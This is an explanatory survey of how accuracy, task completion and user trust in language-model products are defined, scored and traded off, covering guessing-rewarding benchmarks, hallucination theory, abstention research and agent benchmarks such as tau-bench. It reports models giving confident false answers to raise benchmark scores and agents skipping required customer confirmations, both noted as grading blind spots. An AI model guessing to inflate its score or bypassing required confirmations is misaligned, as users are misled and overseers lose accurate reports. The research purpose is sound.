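# Trade-offs among accuracy, task completion and user trust in deployed language-model systems

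## What do accuracy, task completion and trust mean, and what is a trade-off between them?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People use them to look up facts, write software, carry out tasks on websites and ask about their health. People judging these products usually consider three qualities: accuracy (whether the product's statements are correct), task completion (whether it gets the job done) and trust (whether users are willing to depend on it). Developers often talk as though improving one must worsen another. Whether they are right depends on how we define the three qualities and "trade-off", and people use all four terms loosely.

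### The model, the harness and the deployed system

On its own, a model only turns text into text. To book a clinic appointment, it also needs instructions, tools such as a browser or a connection to the clinic's calendar, a record of what it has done so far, and a rule for when to stop. Engineers call this software the harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define it as three procedures that run in a loop. One builds the model's input at each step, another carries out the action the model outputs and records the result, and the third decides whether to continue. The model and harness together make an agent, and the deployed system is the agent that users interact with.

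*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed way to define "scaffold" and "harness". Some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, although in practice the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold during the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

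A model's accuracy score depends partly on the harness, so a score reported without naming the harness is incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (which anyone can download) in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness, together with how well it suited the particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results. On 23 questions about long patient histories, the model Gemma4-26B-A4B averaged 49% correct in one harness and 77% in another. The models tested were mid-sized, and the share of variation could differ for the largest commercial models.

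### Why benchmark accuracy stopped being enough

Researchers long compared models mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items scored against reference answers. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) give two reasons why benchmarks are no longer enough. First, generated text is open-ended, so comparing it with a reference answer misses much of what makes it good or bad. Second, many products now use the same general-purpose model, and their users need different things. The "gap" in the title is the difference between what a technology can do and what people need in the setting where they use it.

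Liao and Xiao cite a similar shift over seventy years of evaluation in computing, where the main concern moved from whether the machine ran without failing to its speed, then to how well people performed with it, how easy it was to use, and finally how using it felt. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2022), Piorkowski, Ostrand and colleagues made the practical argument that high accuracy does no good in a system that people cannot or will not operate. Agents added another reason to look beyond accuracy, since a system that acts can give correct answers and still leave the work undone. Levinson and Feldman's taxonomy in *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) goes beyond accuracy, completion and trust to include cost, speed, security and compliance with policy.

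### One appointment, several ways to fail

Suppose a patient types, "Book me the earliest blood test next week at the Elm Street clinic, and tell me whether I have to fast."

Accuracy is the share of all questions or claims that the system gets right, and unanswered questions do not count as right. Other scoring rules penalize errors more than blanks, so a system's score depends on the rule used. Task completion is the share of tasks in which the system reaches the required end state, which here is an entry in the clinic's database with the right patient, test, place and time. Trust is the patient's willingness to depend on the assistant when a mistake would have consequences, in this case a wasted morning.

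An assistant can complete a task and have the user's trust but still give inaccurate information. For example, it books a test for a patient who trusts it, but wrongly tells the patient that fasting is unnecessary. The patient eats breakfast, and the laboratory cannot use the sample.

Or the message gives the earliest slot as Tuesday at 9.20 and the fast as eight hours, both correct. The patient trusts it and turns up on Tuesday, but the booking tool had timed out and there is no appointment. Anthropic's guide draws the same line with a flight: an agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. (In the flight version the message is false as well, so accuracy goes down along with completion.)

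A system can also be accurate and complete the task without being trusted. If the booking exists and the fasting advice is right, but the patient believes neither, they call the clinic to check and save no time.

The most troublesome case is when the system books an appointment at the wrong clinic and the patient never checks the booking. The system has been inaccurate and has not completed the task, but because the patient still trusts it, nobody catches the error before the day of the appointment.

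These definitions are not exact. Task completion is judged against a chosen end state, and the person who wrote the test may not want what the user wants. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on web errands for simulated users, each played by a language model. In one task, the user asked to confirm a fixed price before any job offer went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The automatic checker marked the task as failed, but the simulated user rated it five out of five. Conversely, when an agent fully completed a task that a simulated user had put in their own words, that user gave the top satisfaction rating only 62.7% of the time. Simulated users are only indirect evidence about people. Accuracy is also related to, but different from, what Levinson and Feldman call completeness, which is how fully a response covers what the question required.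 Every sentence in a reply about fasting could be correct even if the reply leaves out whether the patient may drink water.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on trust in machines starts from Lee and See's 2004 definition in *Trust in automation*, which calls trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, also much cited, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us* joins the two by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and forms an intention as a result. For example, a patient whose opinion of an assistant hasn't changed can let it book a blood test but not an operation.

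Trustworthiness is the property of a system that would justify trust in it, and a system can have it without being trusted. The international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Reliability, meaning that the system keeps working correctly over time, is only one part of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust that is justified, because the evidence for it is good, from trust that is well-grounded, because its object really is trustworthy. Twenty correct bookings in a row may justify a patient's trust in an assistant, but that trust is not well-grounded if the assistant was just lucky.

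Some philosophers would object to saying that users trust a language-model system. On a common view, trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them, and it is hard to see how a booking assistant could betray anyone either. Lee and See's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that a person expects help and has something at stake. This is a weaker notion than trust between friends, but researchers can measure it.

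Reliance is what people do. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it does not determine whether they do. Operators may trust a device but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. If a clinic closes its telephone line and takes bookings only through the assistant, reliance will go up while trust may well go down.

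Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A high acceptance rate does not show that reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis note that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without distinguishing good advice from bad, and so will also accept the advice when it is wrong.

### What a trade-off is

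Suppose the clinic's appointments fill quickly and the assistant can take only a limited number of steps before its session expires. Its designers can have it use those steps to check facts before stating them or to complete the booking. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Version of the assistant | Bookings completed, per 100 requests | Statements correct, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
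| No checks | 90 | 80 |
| Two checks | 84 | 90 |
| Five checks | 70 | 95 |
| Two checks against an out-of-date page | 80 | 82 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The frontier, often called the Pareto frontier, is the set of achievable systems that no other achievable system dominates. If the table lists everything the designers could build, the first three versions lie on the frontier. Choosing among them is then a trade-off in the strict sense, because moving from one to another always improves one quality and worsens the other.

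The version that consults an out-of-date page is below the frontier, because pointing it at the current page improves both columns. A team that had built only this version and the one with no checks would see ten bookings lost for two correct statements gained. They might conclude that improving accuracy means losing many bookings, when the result reflects a bad design. The frontier also depends on the tools available. A quicker connection to the clinic's calendar would let the assistant check more facts and finish more bookings.

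Much of the published evidence on trade-offs has this ambiguity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, concludes that improving one desirable property of an AI system tends to worsen another. One of its main examples is a 2024 experiment on image classifiers by Kemmerzell and Schreiner. Adding noise during training to protect people's privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Training on more varied images, which was meant to make the classifiers more robust, also raised accuracy and reduced privacy and fairness only slightly. No method improved everything, so some conflict may be real, but its size depended heavily on the method. The experiment also did not test task completion or user trust, and the survey finds no shared framework for comparing such losses.

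Two measures can be weakly correlated without there being a trade-off between them. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) analysed raw data from 73 studies of people using software and found a correlation of only 0.164 between how effectively people worked and how satisfied they were. At that level, one measure accounts for under 3% of the variation in the other. An earlier review by Nielsen and Levy had found that people preferred the interface they performed best with in about three-quarters of cases. These findings are compatible, because people can usually prefer the interface they perform best with even if effectiveness and satisfaction are only weakly linked across individual people and tasks. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) disputed the weak link, with evidence for a single underlying quality of usability that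 has objective and subjective parts. None of these results suggests that satisfying users makes them less effective, since even the low correlation found in 2007 is positive.

For language-model agents the link may be weaker still. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 transcripts of agents serving simulated customers. Of the conversations the raters found satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Satisfaction is related to trust but is not the same, and the raters were not the customers. Still, their satisfaction was essentially no guide to whether the agent had succeeded. That is a reason not to use either measure as a stand-in for the other, but it leaves open whether an agent could do well on both.

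Correlations describe the systems and users observed, while a frontier describes what could be built. Accuracy and completion can therefore be positively correlated across products even when there is a trade-off between them in each product's design. Better models might raise both, for example, while the designers of each product still had to choose how many steps to use for checking.

Trust doesn't fit well on the frontier, which assumes that more of each quality is better. More trust is better only until it matches the system's capability. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, so it makes more sense for the axis to measure how closely trust matches capability. Reducing trust by default is also risky. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which is about people looking for health information, warns that lower trust can lead them to avoid a system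 altogether without making them better at judging its answers.

### Three senses of "separable"

Whether accuracy, completion and trust can be pulled apart is really three questions, because qualities can be measured separately, improved separately or valued separately.

Measuring accuracy, task completion and trust separately mostly requires collecting different evidence for each. Anthropic's guide recommends checking the final state of the database for completion and using a separate rubric for the quality of the conversation. *GAUGE* found that an automated judge that read the whole transcript, including the agent's use of its tools, did far better than one that rated only how the conversation felt. Of the conversations the first judge approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it scored. Users' answers are enough to measure trust as an attitude, but measuring whether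 that trust is warranted also requires a comparison with how well the system performs.

When a system is below the frontier, there is often a repair that improves one quality without changing the others, such as fixing the booking tool that timed out. No such repairs remain once the system is on the frontier. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that harness changes can be repairs of this kind, since they usually altered how often an agent produced an answer more than they altered the scores on questions that the agents answered in common.

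Valuing accuracy, task completion and trust separately would mean deciding what an extra point of accuracy is worth without considering the other two, as in a weighted sum. Piorkowski and colleagues come close to this when they argue that the weights should vary with the use, with ease of use counting for more in a system that sorts social media posts and accuracy for more in one that diagnoses cancer. But they put accuracy first in the cancer case only if the system is good enough in other respects for people to be willing and able to use it. A weighted sum can't include this minimum requirement, because high enough accuracy would make up for doctors not using the system at all. Trust is even harder to value separately because it can be helpful or harmful. The patient's trust in the fasting advice is useful if the advice is right, but if the advice is wrong, trust leads the patient to follow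 it and spoil the test.

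## How is accuracy scored, and when does the score reward guessing?

Accuracy gives a point only for a right answer, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Many school exams are scored this way, and students soon learn to guess rather than leave blanks.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Guessing therefore never does worse in expectation than abstaining, and it does better whenever the answer has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature article written mostly by OpenAI researchers. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them earns the point, at least one must have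 some chance of earning it, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes.

### Putting a price on errors

Graders can change this by deducting L points for each wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), while abstaining still scores 0. Answering is better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently when p > L/(1 + L). The confidence threshold, t, is therefore L/(1 + L).

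A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The penalty L needed for a threshold t is L = t/(1 − t). Graders can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding t points for each abstention. For example, giving 75% credit for abstaining has the same effect as deducting 3 points for each error.

Two hypothetical assistants face the same 100 questions. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Assistant B gets 68 right and 2 wrong, and declines 30.

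| Penalty per error (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 66 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 62 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | 50 |

A scores higher when errors carry no penalty, and B scores higher at every other penalty in the table. They tie at a penalty of two-thirds of a point, where the threshold is 40%. If A and B run on the same model and differ only in when they abstain, then A gets 12 right and 18 wrong on the 30 questions that B declines, or 40% right. Answering those questions therefore raises A's score only if the threshold is below 40%.

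Because B is more cautious, its users get 12 fewer correct answers. Whether avoiding errors is worth that loss depends on how much harm an error does, but plain accuracy ranks B lower regardless of the harm.

### Why models produce falsehoods at all

In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Nature article, reports this result.

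The explanation in the Nature article begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. That text contains mistakes, but Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would produce errors even if every sentence in it were true. They compare producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and we can count a statement as "true" whenever its probability is above some cutoff. They test this judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. The model's rate of producing errors must then be at least about twice the rate at which the judge is wrong. (The "about" covers two corrections, which are small when false answers far outnumber valid ones and when the model's probabilities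 roughly match the frequencies in its training text.)

A model will produce errors wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only have picked them up from its training text. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but an ordinary person's may appear in a single obituary. For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

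Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because of a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, then about a fifth of the birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on answers missing from the data. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no model could predict those better than chance.

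This result holds for a simplified setting in which users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. It also does not explain some errors, such as the references to books and articles that models have often invented, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from how models store such facts.

The result also doesn't mean that a finished product has to hallucinate, because developers can teach the model to abstain during post-training, the stage after pretraining in which they adjust its behaviour. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, explains that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but a model can avoid hallucinating on those questions by declining to answer them.

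### Benchmarks that reward the guess

Post-training can teach models to abstain, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the scores developers use to choose between models and training methods. They examined ten prominent evaluations, drawn from four leaderboards in mid-2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". For instance, GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without that option, and SWE-bench, a test of software repair, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair.

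The exception was WildBench, where a grading model gives replies to real users' requests a score out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply containing a hallucination.

The researchers also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy o4-mini wins, although it made almost four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1, the scores per 100 questions are about −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini. (Both would have done better by declining everything.)

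The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini's abstentions also look well chosen, because when told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right.

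### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model given the rule can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. In a closed rubric, which is the usual arrangement, the question doesn't include the rule for scoring errors.

A February 2026 test of the idea used SimpleQA again, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compared each model's ordinary answers with the results of a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice independently and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score per question without this check, then with it.

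| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

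The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (first column). A developer who looked only at that number would have rejected a method that reduced errors in all four models. With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at all the thresholds tested (0, 50%, 75% and 90%).

Abstaining is pointless at a threshold of 0, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. The gain at that threshold therefore doesn't show that abstaining has no downside. The check also takes extra runs of the model for every question, and the experiment didn't adjust for this extra computation.

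Stating the penalty helped even without the check. GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher.

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy discourages a useful method and that open rubrics encourage it. It does not show that accuracy-based benchmarks caused today's models to guess. Testing that would require comparing two models trained alike but selected by different scores. The incentive argument is still strong because developers compete on benchmark accuracy.

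### AA-Omniscience and the current standings

One widely reported benchmark now penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Models answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools. They receive instructions to answer only if they are confident and to treat abstaining as better than being wrong. A separate model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

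The benchmark reports three main figures:

- Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, as before.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which includes partially correct answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. This is the penalty rule with L = 1.

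For the two invented assistants, the figures come out as follows.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% (20 of 20) | 6% (2 of 32) |
| Net score | 60 | 66 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 20% | 3% |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A's rate is 100% because it gave a wrong answer whenever it lacked the right one, yet four out of five of its answers are right.

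When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a system that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a lot, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines often.

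Claude Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate a little over half. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, has an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so it gets about 5% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Claude Fable 5.2 about 43 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 44, a tie given the rounding. With a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would be far ahead, with roughly 16 to −29. The better choice for recalling facts therefore changes when the threshold is around 75%. This is only a rough guide, because either model might decline more questions if the instructions stated a heavier penalty.

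Models are instructed to answer only if "confident", with no number to define whether that means 50% or 90% sure. The net score favours models that use 50% as the threshold.

Models with similar net scores can also behave very differently. On the older question set, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate, while Gemini 4 Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate. A model's overall result can improve even as it guesses more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the benchmark over Claude Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

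The benchmark also feeds into Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, according to Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) another 5%. This is a change from the leaderboards of 2025, since wrong guesses now lower a headline score. But the combined score can also fall when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 10 out of 19, or 53%. In a simple weighted sum, its contribution to the index falls from 10.50 points to 10.47. The net score avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty for each error.

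### Calibration, and the curve of error against share answered

A threshold is useful only if the system can estimate how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days, and the same holds for every other percentage. If a system is "90% sure" of answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer many questions it should decline.

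A system that gets 80% of questions right and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which questions to decline. Confidence helps with that decision only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration also doesn't measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that is always wrong has no calibration error if it gives every answer 0% confidence.

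The curve of error against share answered shows how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, then keeps only the top tenth, the top two-tenths, and so on up to all of them. Each step gives one point on the curve, which plots the share of kept answers that are wrong (selective risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard terms.

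If assistants A and B run on the same model, they are two points on the same curve of error rate against share of questions answered. A answers every question and gets 20% wrong, while B answers 70% of the questions and gets 3% of those wrong. If the model's confidence ranked its answers perfectly, it could answer 80% of the questions with no errors. The error rate would stay at 20% however many questions it answered if its confidence were worthless. B's error rate is close to the ideal of zero, so this model's confidence is a good guide to which answers are correct.

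Raising the threshold moves a system along its curve, so it answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors. Better knowledge or better confidence estimates can lower the whole curve, so the system makes fewer errors while answering just as many questions. Published scores usually give only one point on each model's curve. Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions than Gemini 4 Carbon and gets more of its answers wrong, but we can't tell from this which model has the lower curve.

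### Teaching a model to abstain

Terven and colleagues tried two ways of improving abstention in Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The first was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its high-scoring answers more likely. The score depended on a confidence threshold written in the question. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above the threshold.

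The simpler baseline prompted the original model to assess whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a calibrated probability and compared that with the threshold. On 2,000 trivia questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the baseline answered 20.2% of the questions on average, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. With the trained selector, the system answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. Because the selector improved both figures, the baseline was well short of the best possible curve.

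Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions on a single machine, and a large laboratory might get a different result. On a second set of questions from a different source, the selector beat the baseline but did worse than declining every question. A product team that tunes abstention on one kind of question should therefore test it again before using it on another.

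There is also evidence that models sometimes answer despite internal signs that they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. Before a model produced its first word, they measured how strongly it favoured a word that would begin an answer over one that would begin an abstention. This preference was weaker for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it separated the two imperfectly, and the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

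The researchers traced the preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers favoured answering, and those in later layers favoured abstaining, but often too weakly to offset the earlier ones. A small add-on program that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. This suggests that some hallucinations come from failing to use information the model already has. However, the study dealt with missing context, and its largest models had about 35 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to forgotten facts, such as a birthday, or to larger models.

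### Where right, wrong and "I don't know" run out

All these scores assume that an answer is right, wrong or missing. Short factual questions come close to that, but many real answers don't. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the date is in October, the vague answer is true and may be all the user needs, yet a strict grader gives it nothing. The same grader has no place for "I would guess September", which tells the user both the guess and the doubt. (How users react to such doubt is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

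AA-Omniscience grades some imprecise answers as "partially correct". For example, one question asks for the heat content of a fuel to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and an answer of 25 counts as partially correct. It adds nothing to the net score, the same as an abstention, although an engineer making a rough estimate would much prefer 25 to no answer. A model can also avoid the penalty for wrong answers by being vague when it is unsure, which users may or may not want.

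Longer answers are even harder to score. A reply about preparing for a blood test might contain ten claims, nine right and one wrong. It counts as wrong if graded as a whole and as 90% accurate if each claim is graded separately. But when claims are graded separately, an assistant can raise its score by leaving out every claim it is less sure of, including the ones the patient most needs.

Graders also make mistakes. Terven and colleagues note that automatic matching can reject a valid answer because its wording isn't on the reference list. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models used as judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics.

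The threshold also uses the same penalty for every error, although some errors are more serious than others. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Even for the elevator, overstating the limit is worse than understating it. These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose assistant A makes 20 errors and B makes two. Each error loses 1 point, except that one of B's is a dangerous statement about a medicine and loses 50. A then scores 60 and B scores 17.

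Some benchmarks have begun to treat certain errors as disqualifying. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test built by the company Harvey, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is closer to how a law firm would react to an invented precedent, but someone still has to decide which hallucinations are material.

Open rubrics are also an incomplete solution, because people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A patient who asks whether to fast before a blood test doesn't state a confidence threshold, so the system has to infer the stakes from the question. The formula for t also includes no penalty for abstaining, though abstaining often has drawbacks when someone needs help.

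## How is task completion measured, and do agents that finish more also overstep more?

When an agent books, buys or sends something, graders look at what it changed, because comparing its words with a reference answer isn't enough. In end-state grading, they run the agent in a simulated business and then check whether the records show the correct changes and no others. After the blood-test request, the clinic's database should contain the new booking, and every other appointment should be unchanged.

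*τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of a task-completion benchmark. It simulates two customer-service desks, one for a shop (115 tasks) and one for an airline (50 tasks). Each desk has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. It reveals details as the conversation goes on, so the agent has to ask for what it needs.

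In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores zero, regardless of its tone.

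This kind of grading needs tasks with a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find instructions that allowed two outcomes, then rewrote those instructions. The check is fast and involves no opinion, but it doesn't suit requests such as "find us somewhere nice for dinner", which many outcomes would satisfy.

In 2024 the best model tested, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, though those scores are now out of date. When the researchers removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell only from 61% to 57% in the shop, but from 33% to 11% at the airline. Most of the shop tasks it passed had required common sense rather than the written rules. An agent can therefore get a high completion score on a test if it can guess the rules.

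### What a correct end state can hide

The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return. If the agent skips this step and the customer did want the return, the database still ends up correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, describing a pass as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for success. Checking the final database also can't detect an agent that tells someone else a customer's private details, because doing so doesn't change the records.

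The simulated customer is another source of error. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs by GPT-4o and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Simulated customers can also be too easy-going; one, for example, accepted a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking that it had the features the instruction asked for. Real customers do this too, so the researchers argue that agents should be able to handle it.

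Later benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. τ³-bench adds telephone conversations and a large, unorganized collection of documents for the agent to search. EVA-Bench, for voice agents, scores whether the agent kept to the policy as well as whether it finished, so skipping a required confirmation lowers the score. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, checks for collateral damage. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds customers whose emotions affect their behavior, and its tasks need 6.5 tool calls on average, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench. *T1-Bench* (2026) also uses a simulated customer, for searches, bookings and cancellations that span several services.

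### Succeeding every time

An average completion rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged across tasks. If each run has a 90% chance of success, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%. With a 99% chance per run, it is 92%.

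The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the agent with a 90% chance of success per run, pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. This measure suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working attempt. In customer service, each attempt reaches a customer, so pass^k is the better measure.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

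pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, 35 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 50%.

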